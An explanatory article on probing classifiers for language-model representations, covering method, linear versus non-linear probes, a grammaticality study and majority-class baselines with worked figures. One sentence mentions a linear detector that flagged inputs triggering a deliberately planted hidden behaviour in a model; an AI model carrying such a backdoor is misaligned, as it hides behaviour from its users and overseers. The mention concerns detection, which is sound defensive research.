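# Probing pretrained representations with classifiers: method, baselines and pitfalls

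## How a probing experiment works and what is inferred from it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger neural network after that network has been trained. The probe receives a vector and predicts some property of the text that produced it, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If it predicts well on text outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the vectors carry information about that property. The method emerged in natural language processing around 2015, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks compute internally.

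Researchers came to need tools like probing because engineers changed how they build language systems. Older translation systems had separate components for inflection, word order and vocabulary, and a person could inspect each one. A neural network trained end to end turns input text into output text without such components. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe much of the early analysis work as an attempt to find out how the linguistic concepts that engineers used to supply by hand appear in these networks.

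### Vectors, layers, words and tags

A language model first cuts a text into units (whole words, pieces of words or single characters) and assigns each unit a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, using the vectors it receives for that position and others. The vector for a word or sentence at a given layer is its representation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a representation has 4,096 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, so a linguist learns nothing by just looking at them.

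Linguistic labels attach to words in a text. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) uses the German sentence "Obama empfängt Netanyahu in der Hauptstadt der USA" (Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of the USA) as an example. The sentence has eight word tokens (occurrences of words) but only seven word types (distinct word forms), because "der" occurs twice.

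A part-of-speech tag gives the grammatical category of a token, such as noun, finite verb, preposition or article. The tag sets in the 2019 study have 42 categories for English and 54 for German. Morphological tags also give case, number, gender, person and tense. The study's data contain 509 of these combined tags for German and 1,004 for Czech. In the example, the first "der" is a dative singular feminine article and the second is a genitive plural one. The same type can therefore take different tags at different tokens, and only the rest of the sentence determines which tag is correct.

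### The procedure

The experimenter begins with a property and a corpus in which every word is labelled for that property. Together, the property and the data make up the probing task. Ideally, human annotators supply the labels. If no hand-labelled corpus exists, an automatic tagger can supply them, though some will be wrong. Belinkov and colleagues used automatic part-of-speech and morphological tags because they also wanted to study the half of the translation model that produces text. This required sentences paired with their translations, which rarely come with hand-made tags.

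Belinkov (2021) gives a notation for the experiment in *Probing Classifiers*. The original model $f$ computes a representation $f_l(x)$ of an input $x$ at layer $l$. The probing data pair each input $x$ with a label $z$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted label.

Next the experimenter runs $f$ over the labelled text and records the vectors. The weights of $f$ stay frozen, including while the probe trains. If the probe's errors were backpropagated into $f$, the model would adapt to the tagging task, and a high score would describe the retrained model rather than the pretrained one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network without affecting it.

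Most models do not work on whole words, which complicates probing. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of segmenting text, merges frequent sequences of characters and splits the remaining words without regard for grammar, so "shooting" can be split into "sho" and "oting". The model then produces two vectors for a word that has only one tag. The experimenter can average the vectors of all the pieces or keep only the vector of the last piece. (In a bidirectional network, "last" means the final piece for the left-to-right half and the first piece for the right-to-left half.) Belinkov and colleagues tried both methods on models that translate into English, some built on subword pieces and some on single characters, and probed for full morphological tags. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

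| Unit and pooling | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword pieces, last | 78.5 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Subword pieces, average | 76.3 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Characters, last | 80.5 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| Characters, average | 79.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 |

Using the last unit's vector gives higher accuracy than averaging in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points. This is probably because these languages mark case and number mostly at the ends of words. The last vector takes in the whole word, while the average also includes vectors that the network computed before it reached the ending. In German, switching from averaging to the last unit raises the subword model's score by 2.2 points, slightly more than the character model's 2.0-point lead over it. This matters when comparing papers, because a choice that leaves the model unchanged can affect accuracy about as much as switching models.

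For properties of word pairs, such as the relation between a verb and its object, the same study concatenated the two words' vectors and gave the probe the result.

The experimenter then divides the labelled data into a training set, a test set and sometimes a development set. The probe learns its weights from the training set. The development set is used to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Accuracy is the share of correct labels on the test set, which is not used for training or for choosing settings. For German morphology, Belinkov and colleagues had 14,498 training sentences and 8,172 test sentences. Dividing by sentence makes the test sentences new to the probe, but most of their words are not, since common words appear in both the training and test sets.

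The standard probe is a logistic regression. For each of $K$ possible labels it has a weight vector $w_k$, as long as the representation $h$, and a single number $b_k$. It computes the score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for every label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

If three labels have the scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probe's prediction is the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right label, taken over the $N$ training tokens:

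$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(z_i \mid h_i)$$

In the small example, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is right and 2.41 if the third is. Minimising the loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, as Alain and Bengio point out, and a bad score does not come from an unlucky starting point.

A linear probe's high accuracy also indicates how the vectors are arranged in space. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) proved that a classifier that picks the label with the highest linear score divides the vector space into convex regions, exactly one for each label. If a linear probe for part of speech is accurate, the noun vectors lie together in one region and the verb vectors in another. Köhn considered this a fairly strong statement about how a model arranges its words.

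Finally, the experimenter trains a new probe on each layer and compares the scores. In four-layer translation models, Belinkov and colleagues found that morphological tags were easiest to predict from the first layer, and that accuracy in most cases declined gradually in higher layers. Relations between pairs of words showed the opposite pattern, with the best results from the fourth layer, or the third in the French model. A probe trained on all the layers joined together beat probes trained on any single layer for both kinds of task, so the information is not confined to one layer. These comparisons are often more useful than any single accuracy, because only the vectors change while the type of probe, the data and the labels stay the same.

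### Why one vector, and why a linear probe

A probe usually receives only the vector of the word it classifies, although a tagger built for accuracy would also use the neighbouring words. Telling the dative "der" from the genitive "der" requires information from the surrounding sentence. A probe with access to the neighbours' vectors could extract that information itself, whereas a probe given a single vector can use context only if the model has already encoded it in that vector. In an earlier study, *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) mentioned the possibility of running a recurrent network over the whole sequence of vectors but decided against it because they were interested in the quality of the vectors.

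The same reasoning leads many researchers to keep the probe linear. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers in the vector by weights and add them up. A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron, inserts a hidden layer in between:

$$p(\cdot \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others as they are. The extra step matters for properties that depend on a combination. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two numbers in the vector is positive. No weighted sum of the two separates these cases from the rest, but a hidden layer of four units can. A multilayer probe will therefore find whatever a linear probe finds, given enough data, and some things besides. The trouble is that the experimenter then knows less about who did the work.

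Researchers have used probes of different complexity, even within one group. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues used a hidden layer, typically with 500 units, arguing that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from good representations. A linear probe gave them lower scores but similar trends. By 2019 they had switched to logistic regression, to keep the focus on the representations rather than on tagging performance. Belinkov and Glass report that in the few studies that compared classifiers, deeper probes scored higher but did not change which model or component did best. They also note that in work by Conneau and colleagues on sentence vectors, a deeper probe helped most on tasks that demand more subtle linguistic knowledge, such as predicting the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree. Changing the probe may therefore change the ranking of properties even when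 it does not change the ranking of models.

A linear probe can also be large. The 2019 logistic regression took 4,000 numbers per word as input (500 for each of four layers in two directions). With 509 possible German tags, it had just over two million weights.

### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces the method to two papers from 2015, both on static word vectors, which assign one vector to each word type regardless of context. Köhn objected that researchers had tested such vectors almost only on English and almost only on word similarity. He trained linear classifiers for seven languages, including Basque, Hungarian and Polish, to predict up to seven properties, such as part of speech, case, gender and tense. With the then popular skip-gram vectors, he reached 94.4% on part of speech. When he cut the vectors from 200 numbers to ten, mean accuracy over all the tasks fell by 16 to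 23 points for four of the five methods he compared this way, and by eight for the one that learned from syntactic context.

In the other paper, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used logistic regression to predict facts about countries and cities, rather than grammatical properties, from the vectors of their names. For countries, the classifier was right on 90% of the yes-or-no attributes, against 86% for always giving the more common answer and 96% for a model that received the attributes themselves as input. The classifier also ranked countries well by international dialling code, even though hardly any text discusses dialling codes. It could do this because the vectors predict location very well and dialling codes are related to location: codes that begin with 2 belong mostly to Africa, and codes that begin with 4 to western and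 northern Europe. The classifier did worse than guessing the average on numerical ISO country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order.

In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied the idea to machine translation. According to Belinkov and Glass, they ran the encoders of an English–French and an English–German model over annotated text, trained a logistic regression on the hidden states, and concluded that lower layers preserve local features while upper layers tend to hold more global ones. The word "probe" comes from image recognition, where Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to every layer of a network to predict the same categories as the network itself. In the image model ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Meanwhile, language researchers used the terms "diagnostic classifiers" and "auxiliary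 prediction tasks" for the same experiment.

### Probing a current model for grammaticality

Probing methods have changed less than the models they are applied to. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed six open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with one to nine billion parameters, for whether a sentence is grammatical. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, but this is an imperfect measure of grammaticality because it also depends on what a sentence is about and how common its words are. For example, people are more likely to produce the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than many grammatical sentences with odd meanings. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' internal vectors separate grammaticality from likelihood better than their output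 probabilities do.

The labels took almost no effort to make. The researchers used 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books as the grammatical examples. For the ungrammatical examples, they used copies of these sentences corrupted by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five, or shuffling a stretch of five. As a check, they had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge 5,000 of the corrupted sentences, and it rejected about 94% of them. Because grammaticality is a property of the whole sentence, the probe received the vector at the last token, usually the full stop, which in these models can carry information from all the earlier tokens. They trained a logistic regression probe with a penalty on large weights for each layer and kept the layer that did best on held-out corrupted sentences. This was generally near the middle (layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer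 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B).

Wang and colleagues tested the probes on separate datasets of sentences that linguists had built or judged. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5, however common either label is. On BLiMP, a large English collection, the probes reached between 0.71 and 0.79, while string probability (averaged per token) reached between 0.58 and 0.62. On CoLA, which contains example sentences with acceptability labels, the probes reached roughly 0.75 to 0.82 and string probability roughly 0.63 to 0.69.

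The probes' advantage over string probability shrinks when the task is to choose between two sentences that differ by about a word. String probability is good at this because most of the other factors that affect it are the same in both sentences. On BLiMP's pairs, the probes chose correctly in 80 to 88% of cases and string probability in 75 to 80%, and the two were nearly equal for OLMo-3-7B. String probability did better on some constructions. On pairs that test ellipsis, for example, it was more accurate in all six models, with 84% against the probe's 71% in Gemma-2-2B.

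Wang and colleagues ran two further tests of what the probe had learned. The first used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible ("The actor won the award" against "The actor won the battle"). The probe did clearly worse than string probability on these, as a measure of grammar should. The second applied the English-trained probe to six other languages. With Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.83 on Swedish and 0.70 on Japanese, where string probability scored 0.66 and 0.59. On Dutch sentence pairs, string probability scored higher in all four models they tried, though by only two points in the largest.

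The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47). Yet a linear regression on the same last-token vector explained between 51 and 68% of the variance in string probability, so one vector can evidently support successful probes for several properties. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models acquire, to some extent, an implicit distinction between grammaticality and likelihood. The design supports this conclusion better than most, because the linguists' sentences offered few cues to a probe that had only learned to detect shuffled words.

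### From an accuracy to a claim about the model

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what. Researchers have taken a high score as evidence that the representations are of good quality, or that the information in them is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Some have also taken it to explain how the model does its own task. Researchers have taken a low score as a sign that the information is missing. This inference is weak because, as Barez and colleagues note, the probe may lack the capacity to find information that is there.

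The positive inference goes from "a probe can predict the property" to "the model represents the property", and then to "the model uses it". To reach the last conclusion from a result such as the 78.5% for German morphological tags in the table above, a researcher has to accept six premises.

1. The accuracy beats label frequencies. A classifier that ignores its input can always answer with the commonest label, and where one label covers most of the words this alone produces a high score.

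2. It beats word identity. Many words nearly always carry the same tag, so a lookup table that gives each word its commonest tag from the training data (the local majority baseline) gets many tokens right without any neural network.

3. It reflects the model's training. A network with random weights also turns different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn from those too. Only the part of the accuracy that such a network cannot match is due to what the model learned.

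4. It reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning. A classifier with two million weights might memorise which words take which tags. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on random ones, is one attempt to measure this.

5. It tracks the property itself and not a correlate. The classifier of Gupta and colleagues predicted dialling codes, but what the vectors offered it was location.

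6. It concerns information that the model uses. The probe stands outside the model, and its success leaves open whether anything in the model's later layers depends on the same information. Not every purpose requires this premise. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector from 2024 for a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, which separated the inputs that set the behaviour off from those that did not with an AUC above 0.99. For an alarm that is enough. A researcher who wants to say how the model arrives at its output has to show that changing the information changes the output.

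## Majority-class baselines: the commonest label overall and for each word

The first two premises above are comparisons between a probe and simple rules that use no vectors. The global majority baseline is the accuracy of giving every word the most common label in the training data. The local majority baseline is the accuracy of the lookup table, which gives each word its own most common label.

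### Definitions and a worked example

Write $\#(z)$ for the number of training tokens with label $z$, and $\#(z,w)$ for the number of training tokens of word type $w$ with that label. The global rule gives every test token the label

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \#(z)$$

The local rule looks up the word first and uses the global label only when the lookup fails:

$$\hat z(w) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_z \#(z,w) & \text{if } w \text{ occurs in the training data} \\ \arg\max_z \#(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

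*Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) writes the same rule with the probability $\#(z,w)/\#(w)$ instead of the count, which picks the same label. When a word has two equally common labels, *Feature-Rich Part-of-speech Tagging for Morphologically Complex Languages* (2019) breaks the tie at random. This study of Bulgarian describes the local rule as standard for part-of-speech tagging.

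Suppose a test set has 100 tokens, 90 of which belong to word types that occur in the training data. The most common training label is "noun", and 30 of the test tokens are nouns, including three of the ten unseen ones. The global rule labels every token "noun" and gets 30 right. The local rule gives each seen word its most common training label, which is correct for 83 of the 90 seen tokens. It labels the ten unseen tokens "noun" and gets three right, for a total of 86. Its seven errors on seen words are tokens with an unusual label for their type, such as "run" as a noun in a corpus where "run" is mostly a verb.

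A probe that scores 88% on this test set is 58 points above the global baseline and two points above the local one. We learn very little from the 58-point margin, because a lookup table that gives each word its most common label would have gained 56 of those points.

Published results can leave the same uncertainty. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed the language model GPT-2 for part of speech and reached 89.56% with a logistic regression and 94.01% with a multilayer perceptron. Their majority baseline, which always predicts the most common tag overall, scored 12.58%. Both probes score far above that, but so would a table that gives each word its most common tag.

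### Why word identity sets the standard

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that word identity is the single most important factor in many common probing tasks. Their lookup table, built from the training labels, correctly tagged 86% of test words in English and Basque, 87% in Finnish, 83% in Turkish and 72% in Marathi.

For words that occur in the training data, the local baseline is also close to the best that word identity can do. A classifier that receives only the word type must give the same label to every token of that type. Let $P(w)$ be the share of tokens that belong to type $w$, and $P(z \mid w)$ the share of those tokens with label $z$. A classifier $f$ of this kind has the accuracy

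$$A(f) = \sum_w P(w)\, P(f(w) \mid w) \;\le\; \sum_w P(w)\, \max_z P(z \mid w)$$

A classifier given only the word itself can reach the highest possible accuracy only by choosing the most common label for each word, as the per-word majority baseline does. Choosing labels at random does not help, because the average over several labels cannot exceed the share of the most common one. A probe that does better on the same words must therefore use information that differs between tokens of the same type, which in practice means context.

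The argument depends on having enough training tokens of each word. If "run" occurs once in the training data, as a noun, the per-word baseline will always label it a noun. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, provide a test of this condition. They trained their probes on all the labels in a corpus of newspaper text, then on 10% of the sentences, and then on 1%, at most about 500 sentences. They probed recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. The table shows tagging accuracy in per cent for a language model that they trained on 63 million sentences. The model's word vectors are the input to its network and contain no information about the surrounding words. The untrained word vectors are random numbers, fixed for each word.

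| Labels used | Local majority | Untrained word vectors | Trained word vectors | Best layer with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 90.1–90.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.1–79.5 | 89.7 | 94.8 |

Zhang and Bowman describe the local baseline as an upper bound for word vectors, but their figures support this only when labels are plentiful. With all the labels, random vectors, which only identify the word, match the baseline to within 0.3 points. Trained word vectors add almost nothing, while the layers with context add seven points. With 1% of the labels, however, trained word vectors beat the baseline by 7.9 points without any context. Training has placed words that behave alike near each other, so the probe can label a rare word correctly because it resembles a common one, whereas the baseline's lookup table treats every word separately.

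The test data must also resemble the training data, because a word's most common label can change from one kind of text to another. "Like" is often a preposition in newspapers and often an interjection in transcribed speech. If the table comes from newspapers and the test set from conversations, the labels in the table are no longer the best ones, and another rule based only on word identity can beat it. This was one reason Belinkov and colleagues used automatic tags in the 2019 translation study described above. They could tag text from the translation data itself, which reduced both the mismatch and the number of unknown words.

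Finally, the lookup table should have separate entries for the same words that have separate vectors in the network. Zhang and Bowman gave their networks a vocabulary of 50,000 words and one shared vector for all other words, and they gave the table a single entry for those other words too. Otherwise the table can have separate entries for words that share a vector in the network, which puts the probe at a disadvantage.

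Where these conditions hold, a score above the local baseline suggests that the probe is using context, but the model need not have learned to encode that context. Even a recurrent network with random weights mixes neighbouring words into its vectors, and one that Zhang and Bowman tested reached 93.8%.

### The standard figure for English

For English part-of-speech tagging, the usual test is the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged corpus of Wall Street Journal articles with a fixed division into training and test sections. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) report a local majority baseline of 91.95% for this division in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. A probe that scores 92% on similar text therefore does only about as well as a lookup table of each word's most common tag.

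The figure depends on the corpus. Zhang and Bowman got 89.9% on the same newspaper text with their restricted vocabulary. The 86% that Pimentel and colleagues reported comes from a treebank of web text, even though one might have expected its coarser tag set to make the task easier. A researcher therefore has to compute the baseline on the probe's own training and test data rather than take it from another paper.

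Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues showed how much the choice of baseline can matter. They trained recurrent networks to translate English into five other languages and probed the encoder, which reads the English sentence. Tagging accuracy was between 90.5 and 92.5% from the first to the fourth layer. Earlier studies of translation models had reported tagging scores well above a majority baseline, but, as the 2018 paper points out, they had used the weak global baseline, which gives every word the most common tag overall. These encoders did no better than the local baseline, which gives each word its own most common tag. Better tagging was possible, since a network they trained directly on the task reached 95.55%.

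The same encoders did much better against the local baseline on semantic tags, which make finer distinctions. "Herself" has a different semantic tag in "Sarah bought herself a book" than in "Sarah herself bought a book", although its part of speech is the same. A table that gives each word a single tag cannot separate the two. The local baseline was 82.0%, and the probes reached 87.2 to 88.6%. Only the semantic tags give evidence of context in the vectors, although raw accuracy was higher on part of speech.

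### How much of the remaining error a probe removes

A gain of four points means more above a baseline of 92% than above one of 60%, because the first baseline leaves only eight points to gain. Error reduction takes account of this. It is the share of the baseline's errors that disappear when the probe replaces the baseline:

$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - A_{\text{baseline}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

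In the example with 100 tokens, the local rule makes 14 errors and the probe makes 12, so the probe removes 14% of the rule's errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses a measure of the same form for probes that predict the location and population of cities and countries. It compares the probe's error with its error on randomly shuffled targets rather than with a majority baseline. The measure is negative when the probe does worse than the comparison, as one of the paper's probes for country population did.

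Belinkov and colleagues (2019) report local baselines for several languages, which makes this calculation possible. The figures below come from translation models that process text character by character. The probe was the logistic regression described above, trained on the joined vectors of all layers. The researchers also report a skyline, a reference score meant as an approximate upper bound. To obtain it, they trained a network of the same design to produce tags instead of translations, then trained the same kind of probe on its vectors. All accuracies are in per cent, and the last column is calculated from them.

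| Task | Local majority | Probe | Skyline | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, German | 88.4 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 48% |
| Part of speech, English | 90.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 58% |
| Part of speech, French | 92.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 50% |
| Morphology, German | 68.3 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 38% |
| Morphology, Czech | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 50% |
| Morphology, Russian | 74.8 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 51% |
| Morphology, French | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 23% |

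The probe beats the local baseline in every row, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the vectors contain a non-trivial amount of morphological information. The baseline also changes the order of the languages. By accuracy, French has the best morphological score, at 88.2%. But a French word form settles most of its tag by itself, and the probe removes only 23% of the errors that the lookup table makes. In Czech the probe scores three points lower and removes half of them. (The comparison of pooling methods in the previous section has a higher score for Czech, 88.3%, also from a character model that translates into English. With that score the two languages tie on accuracy, and the share of errors removed in Czech rises to 60%.)

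Error reduction treats every remaining error as one that a better representation could fix, although some come from wrong labels or truly ambiguous sentences. Comparing the probe with the skyline is a partial check on this. In French the skyline is 11.1 points above the baseline, and the probe closes 3.5 points of that gap, or 32%. In Czech the probe closes 14.8 of 20.1 points, or 74%. Czech still ranks above French, so a lower ceiling in French does not explain the difference. Error reduction is also unstable near the top of the scale. If the baseline is 98% and the probe scores 99%, that one point removes half the errors, and a few mislabelled words could undo the result. It is best to report both accuracies alongside error reduction.

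### When a probe scores below the baseline

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, wanted to find out which individual numbers in a vector carry which linguistic properties. They first checked that their probes worked. They trained a recurrent translation model and a recurrent language model for each language. They then trained a logistic regression on 20,000 automatically tagged sentences and tested it on 4,000 more.

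| Accuracy (%) | Local majority | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French, morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| English, part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English, semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| German, part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German, morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

According to the paper's text, the probes beat the local baseline everywhere except on French part of speech, where the language model's probe scored 92.4% against the baseline's 92.8%. The table shows a second, larger exception on French morphology, where the translation model's probe scored 88.0% against the baseline's 89.5%.

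The French result differs from the one in the 2019 study. The two probes have nearly the same accuracy on French morphology, 88.0% and 88.2%, but one makes 14% more errors than its lookup table and the other makes 23% fewer. The two teams drew their sentences from different texts, and Dalvi and colleagues built their table from almost twice as many training sentences. A reader therefore can't tell from an accuracy of 88% alone whether a French probe has learned anything beyond each word's most common label.

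A probe can score below the baseline even when the vectors contain the information it needs. The untrained word vectors in Zhang and Bowman's experiment differ from word to word, so they contain everything the lookup table uses, but with 1% of the labels the probe scored more than two points below the table. The table receives the word's identity directly, while the probe has to learn from examples which regions of a space with hundreds of dimensions belong to which label.

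A probe's settings can also lower its score. Dalvi and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights in an English tagging probe while leaving the vectors unchanged. Accuracy was 94.0% without a penalty. A strong penalty reduced it to 82.8%, far below the local baseline of 91.6%, and the strongest penalties reduced it to 14.3%, presumably because the probe was giving every word the same tag. For their main results they used a weak penalty, which reduced accuracy only slightly on the English task. They did not report a separate search for French.

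A probe's results can provide good evidence of context even when the probe is less accurate overall than the table. In the example with 100 tokens, the table mislabels seven seen tokens whose label is unusual for their word. Suppose a probe gets all seven right but misses ten of the 83 seen tokens that the table labels correctly, and does as well as the table on unseen words. Its accuracy is 83%, three points below the table's. But it correctly labels seven tokens that it would have mislabeled from word identity alone. An experimenter would notice this only by scoring the ambiguous words separately.

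Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from a low score. Probes on the word vectors of their translation models tagged about 88% of the Penn Treebank correctly, four points below the per-word baseline, and they concluded that word vectors without context represent part of speech poorly. But Zhang and Bowman's trained word vectors matched or slightly exceeded the per-word baseline on the same corpus. Vocabulary may explain the difference. Belinkov and colleagues trained their 2018 models on United Nations documents, in which many words from the Wall Street Journal are rare or missing, whereas the baseline was built from the newspaper itself.

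### Unseen words and pairs of words

How the local rule handles words outside its table affects the baseline. The Bulgarian study tried three methods: counting all unseen words as errors, giving them the most common tag among open classes such as nouns and verbs, and guessing a noun tag from the word's last letters. In the example with 100 tokens, counting the ten unseen words as errors lowers the baseline from 86% to 83%. A guesser that got six of them right would raise it to 89%, above the probe's 88%.

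The most common label overall can be a poor fallback for unseen words. If a corpus's most common tag belongs to prepositions or punctuation, this fallback will mislabel nearly every unseen word, because new words are mostly nouns, names, verbs and adjectives. A weak fallback inflates the probe's gain over the baseline. The comparison is fairest when the table can use the same evidence as the model. A model that reads characters can use the ending of an unknown word, so a table with a suffix guesser is a better match for it. With any fallback, the gain still mixes seen and unseen words, and separating them requires at least the out-of-vocabulary rate.

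When the task is to label relations between words, the baseline uses pairs of words. A dependency analysis, for example, links heads to modifiers and labels each link. In "Obama receives Netanyahu", "receives" is the head of both names, "Obama" is its subject and "Netanyahu" its object. For this task, Belinkov and colleagues gave each pair of head and modifier its most common label in the training data. If a pair did not occur there, they used the modifier's most common label, whatever its head. If "receives" and "Netanyahu" were such a pair, the baseline would predict the label that "Netanyahu" most often has.

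On dependency labels, this baseline's accuracy ranged from 59.4% in Russian to 72.4% in French, and the probes' accuracy from 89.6% to 94.4%. The probes made 73 to 80% fewer errors than the baseline, a considerably larger reduction than in part-of-speech tagging. In English the probe was more accurate on part of speech (95.8%) than on dependency labels (93.4%), but it reduced errors by 58% on part of speech and by 80% on dependency labels.

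A weaker baseline explains part of that difference. Most pairs of words are rare, so pairs lack adequate counts much more often than single words do. A probe that has learned from "receives Obama" can label "receives Netanyahu" without using the rest of the sentence if the two names have similar vectors. Beating a table of pairs is therefore weaker evidence of context than beating a table of words.

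Pimentel and colleagues found that a lookup table got 86% of English part-of-speech tags and 68% of English dependency labels right. They argue that tasks of this kind hide how much syntax a model encodes, and they propose a harder task, full parsing, in which the probe must also find the head of each word. But tagging can still be useful for comparing models if the experimenter reports the table's score. Even a strong table leaves perhaps one word in ten on which context can matter, which is enough for a comparison when the test set has tens of thousands of words.

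### Skewed labels and balanced accuracy

When one label is much more common than the others, even the global baseline can be high. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also probed GPT-2 for coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Always predicting the more common answer was right 78.33% of the time. Their logistic regression scored 81.21%, so it made only 13% fewer errors than the baseline.

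Balanced accuracy is a common remedy. It is the average, over the $K$ labels, of the share of each label's tokens that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{z=1}^{K} \frac{\text{correct tokens with label } z}{\text{all tokens with label } z}$$

A classifier that always predicts the same label is right on every example with that label and wrong on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is $1/K$, or 50% with two labels, however skewed they are. Balanced accuracy also separates probes with the same ordinary accuracy. On the coreference data, a probe with 81% accuracy might be right on 81% of both the common and the rare answers, for a balanced accuracy of 81%, or on 95% of the common answers and 31% of the rare ones, for a balanced accuracy of 63%.

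Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of guessing the most frequent label, but a classifier can still gain from knowing which word it is labelling. Word-level tasks therefore still need a per-word baseline, also scored by balanced accuracy. This baseline is a table that assigns one label to each word, and the best label depends on the metric. For ordinary accuracy, it is the label $z$ with the highest count $\#(z,w)$ for the word $w$; for balanced accuracy, it is the one with the highest $\#(z,w)/\#(z)$, because each token of a rare label counts for more. For example, if a word occurs 60 times as a noun and 40 times as a verb in a corpus with 30,000 nouns and 10,000 verbs, the table should list it as a noun for ordinary accuracy and as a verb for balanced accuracy. An experimenter who reports balanced accuracy but uses the table built for ordinary accuracy sets the baseline too low.

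### Baselines in recent probing papers

The studies by Belinkov and colleagues and by Dalvi and colleagues used recurrent models, which transformers have since replaced, and their probe scores do not carry over to current systems. But the baselines depend only on the labelled data, so they apply to any model probed with the same training and test sets, and computing them requires only counting.

Recent papers often leave out majority-class baselines. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or a noun is plural. In English, linear probes were right about 90 to 100% of the time at every layer. The main text compares these scores with a control task, in which each word form has a random label, but not with a per-word majority baseline, which predicts each form's most common label. That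 baseline would probably score high, since a form like "walked" nearly always has the same inflection. According to the paper's limitations section, the experiments do not separately examine forms with more than one function, such as English verb forms that can be either infinitive or present tense. On those forms, a model that uses context could do better than the per-word baseline.

Some studies need the baseline less. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) further trained Llama-3-8B on text in which they had replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives with related words. They used linear probes, among other methods, to study how this training changes the model's representations. A lookup table scores the same before and after such training, so subtracting its score from both probe scores doesn't change the difference between them.

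Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, make a claim that does depend on it. They probed Llama-3-8B for 17 part-of-speech tags on an English corpus of about 250,000 words. They mainly studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vector as a small number of active features out of a very large set. A probe on these features from layer 30 reached 88% accuracy. When they gave each word type a random tag instead, accuracy fell to 54%, and they concluded that lexical identity plays a minor role.

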